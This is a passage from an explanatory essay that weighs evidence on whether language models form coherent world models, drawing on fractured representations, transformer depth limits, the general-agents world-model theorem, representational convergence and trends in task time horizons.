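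The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a parameter distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it splits one idea into separate pieces that interfere with unrelated ideas.

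This is good evidence that networks that behave identically can have very different internals. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the skull network had only one picture to learn and saw every possible input during training, so learning the two halves separately did not make its output worse. A language model constantly has to process new combinations of familiar things, where separately learned pieces are more likely to cause visible errors. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the network, but they think it might also produce more fragments.

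Their evidence from language models consists of a few striking failures. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one procedure for adding or that it has seen more examples of each kind. Although failures support the hypothesis, successes like this don't count against it, so behaviour alone can't test it properly. A causal intervention could test it better. If editing the mechanism that adds ducks also changed how the model adds pencils, the two sums would share a mechanism.

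Fracture doesn't seem to be inevitable under gradient descent. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and trained the first to make its activations easy to compress. With weight decay, the best version cut the median time to grok the division problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000. The method isn't reliable yet, since one version without weight decay succeeded in only one run out of eight. The experiments also used only small networks.

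They suggest that in large models, subjects with plenty of data become unified while sparsely covered ones stay fractured. The chess results fit this well, since models made illegal moves far more often on boards with randomly placed pieces than in positions common in master games. If they are right, more data would confine incoherence to increasingly rare situations without ever quite removing it.

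### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

The other argument for lasting incoherence concerns what a transformer can compute before it writes anything:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence.
2. Some kinds of state need more sequential steps as the history gets longer.
3. So for each transformer, there is some length of history beyond which it can't track such a state in a single pass.

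If five cups are in the order A B C D E, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. The same swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E. Because the order of the swaps matters, a model can't just count swaps of each kind, as it can count the walker's moves.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, then tracking five cups through unlimited shuffles lies outside TC⁰. Tracking three or four cups is easier because their shuffles break down into simpler calculations that a fixed number of layers can handle.

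So the limit is real, but it matters only for very long histories. The paper by Liu, Ash and colleagues on shortcuts to automata shows that a transformer can track any finite automaton if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the history's length. Small transformers learned a layer-by-layer method for tracking shuffled objects that works this way. If each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, 20 layers are enough for about a million swaps.

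The frontier models that fell to chance on sequences with swaps did so at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, and at most 16 doublings would cover sequences of that length. Developers don't publish how many layers these models have, and a doubling may take more than one layer. Even so, the failures probably come more from the methods the models learned than from the limits of their depth.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. A model that writes "B A C D E" after the first swap needs only one small step to apply the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the history. Tracking 10,000 swaps this way would take about 10,000 written arrangements.

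Most of the incoherence researchers have measured has little to do with this limit. The taxi routes on which the shortest-paths model made errors averaged only about 39 turns. A chess model that receives the complete position doesn't need to track past moves, but it may still output an illegal move. Turning on written reasoning made two Claude models slightly worse at predicting the effects of actions in a grid world.

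### Can a capable agent lack a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that sufficiently general competence requires knowledge of the environment. Their argument runs:

1. An agent pursues a varied set of long goals, and for each one it succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would.
2. Some of these goals offer a choice between two options, and which option is better depends on how likely an action is to have a certain effect.
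3. The agent's choices therefore reveal that probability, and enough choices reveal the probability of every effect of every action.

It follows that anyone could recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

Suppose a stiff door opens with an unknown probability each time an agent pushes it. The agent will push it 100 times and must bet in advance on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. A competent agent bets on "more" when k is low and switches to "at most" when k is high. If the agent switches at about k = 70, the probability that the door opens on each push is about 0.7.

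The theorem limits the error of a recovered probability P:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal length (the largest number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order), and δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Goal length | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
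|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An unreliable agent may still need an accurate world model if its goals are long. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of length 1,001 must model its environment as accurately as an agent that never fails on goals of length 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model of the environment.

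The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an effect has a probability of 0.01, the error for a perfect agent with goals of length 101 can be as large as 0.014, which is more than the probability. So the theorem is consistent with the ignorance of rare cases that the argument from the training objective predicts.

It also assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Some of these assumptions seem to matter less than others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the whole state, provided δ is below 0.5. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic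 resets* (Goyal and Yadav) reaches a similar result for agents that can restart an episode.

Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent can pursue them by moving at random after its first choice. It only has to understand which of two bets is better. If the goals concern what the agent observes, rather than the hidden state behind its observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This matters for language models, which usually see descriptions of a situation and are judged on text.

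The assumption of uniform success is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that has no memory and makes no random choices will fail more often than that on some long goal. They conclude that real agents have accurate models only of the parts of the world they handle well. Language models have memory of a kind, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but the conclusion looks right for them too.

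One response is an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from these agents still became more accurate, at about the predicted rate, as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough for an accurate model, at least in a small world.

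Variety in the training tasks seems harder to do without. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward. In an environment with N states and M actions, the agent's choices provide only N × log₂M bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 100 separate probability distributions, one for each pair of state and action. Reinforcement learning on one narrow kind of task may therefore require little knowledge of the world.

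Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't establish coherence in every sense. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how an agent uses its world model. A large collection of local rules would satisfy it, as long as the rules led to good choices. The proof also uses only the agent's answers to questions posed at the start of an episode, so it doesn't test whether the agent answers the same way after two histories that reach the same state. The theorem implies that if language models come to handle long and varied goals reliably, they can't be badly wrong about how their environment usually behaves, but it doesn't predict that they will ever become that competent.

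### Do larger models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that improving models approach a shared representation of reality. As an argument that incoherence will pass, this needs three claims:

1. More capable models represent the same things more similarly.
2. They do so because they are all approaching the structure of the world.
3. A model that represents this structure will be coherent.

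*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the original test as measuring whether two models place the same items close together. For example, one could compare the ten photographs that an image model represents most like a photograph of a dog with the ten captions that a language model represents most like that photograph's caption. If four of the captions belong to photographs in the first set, the overlap is 40%.

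*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what models converge to. Other researchers doubt how much of the convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested for it again, correcting for similarity that arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using larger models or searching over many layers can raise similarity scores for statistical reasons. After the correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart they placed those neighbours.

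However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers, and concludes that global convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture, and a high score isn't enough to show that two models have learned the same thing about the world. The result doesn't rule out that trained models keep converging as they grow. The study also found that the similarity was mostly in how the models process a question, before they select an answer, and was greatest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

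The step from similarity to truth is the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement could reflect spurious correlations. Models could also agree because they share a mistake. If every model merged the walker's positions 2, 3 and 4 because those positions allow the same next moves, the models would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Models trained on similar text with the same objective are quite likely to share such mistakes.

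Most of the tests also compare representations of fixed things, such as pictures and captions. Coherence over a history requires a model to represent the changes that actions cause, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how models do this. So even if representations are converging, that is weak evidence that the incoherence will go away.

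### What longer tasks imply

Models can complete increasingly long tasks, which might suggest that their incoherence is temporary. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which mostly involve software.

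The inference to coherence looks like this:

1. Models complete much longer tasks than they used to.
2. A longer task requires a model to keep track of a situation over more steps.
3. So models have become more coherent.

Suppose each minute of a skilled person's work corresponds to one step, and a single error ruins the task. To succeed half the time, a model could have about a 1.2% chance of error at each step of a one-hour task, but only 0.04% on a 27-hour task. A model that improved from the first rate to the second would be much better at keeping track of things.

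But a single error rarely ruins a software task. A program's files record its current state, so a model that loses track of what a function does can reread it. Tests also reveal many mistakes. Without lowering its error rate per step, a model could get the same increase in time horizon by catching and repairing 96% of its errors. Some errors do no harm, as in the simulated text adventures. Long tasks may therefore need less coherence than people supposed, or at least less of it inside the model.

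Both explanations are probably partly right. Newer models were much more consistent in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions are short and come with no files to consult, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on outside records. Success on longer tasks doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better internal representations. The theorem about general agents doesn't help much here, because it requires success on every goal in a varied set and measures length in sub-goals, while METR measures average success on a particular set of tasks and task length in hours of human work.

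People have been misled by both the failures and the successes of models on hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a paper by Apple researchers, which reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models, with the gold medals such models went on to win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures were a poor guide to what models would soon achieve, but we can't tell from the medals how the models solved the problems.

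A more direct test would give agents the same long tasks with and without the ability to reread files and run tests. If their time horizon fell back to about an hour without these abilities, most of the progress would have come from using external records well. If it stayed near 27 hours, the models would have to be tracking the situation accurately themselves, in their activations or in their written reasoning. Removing the written reasoning as well would help distinguish the two.
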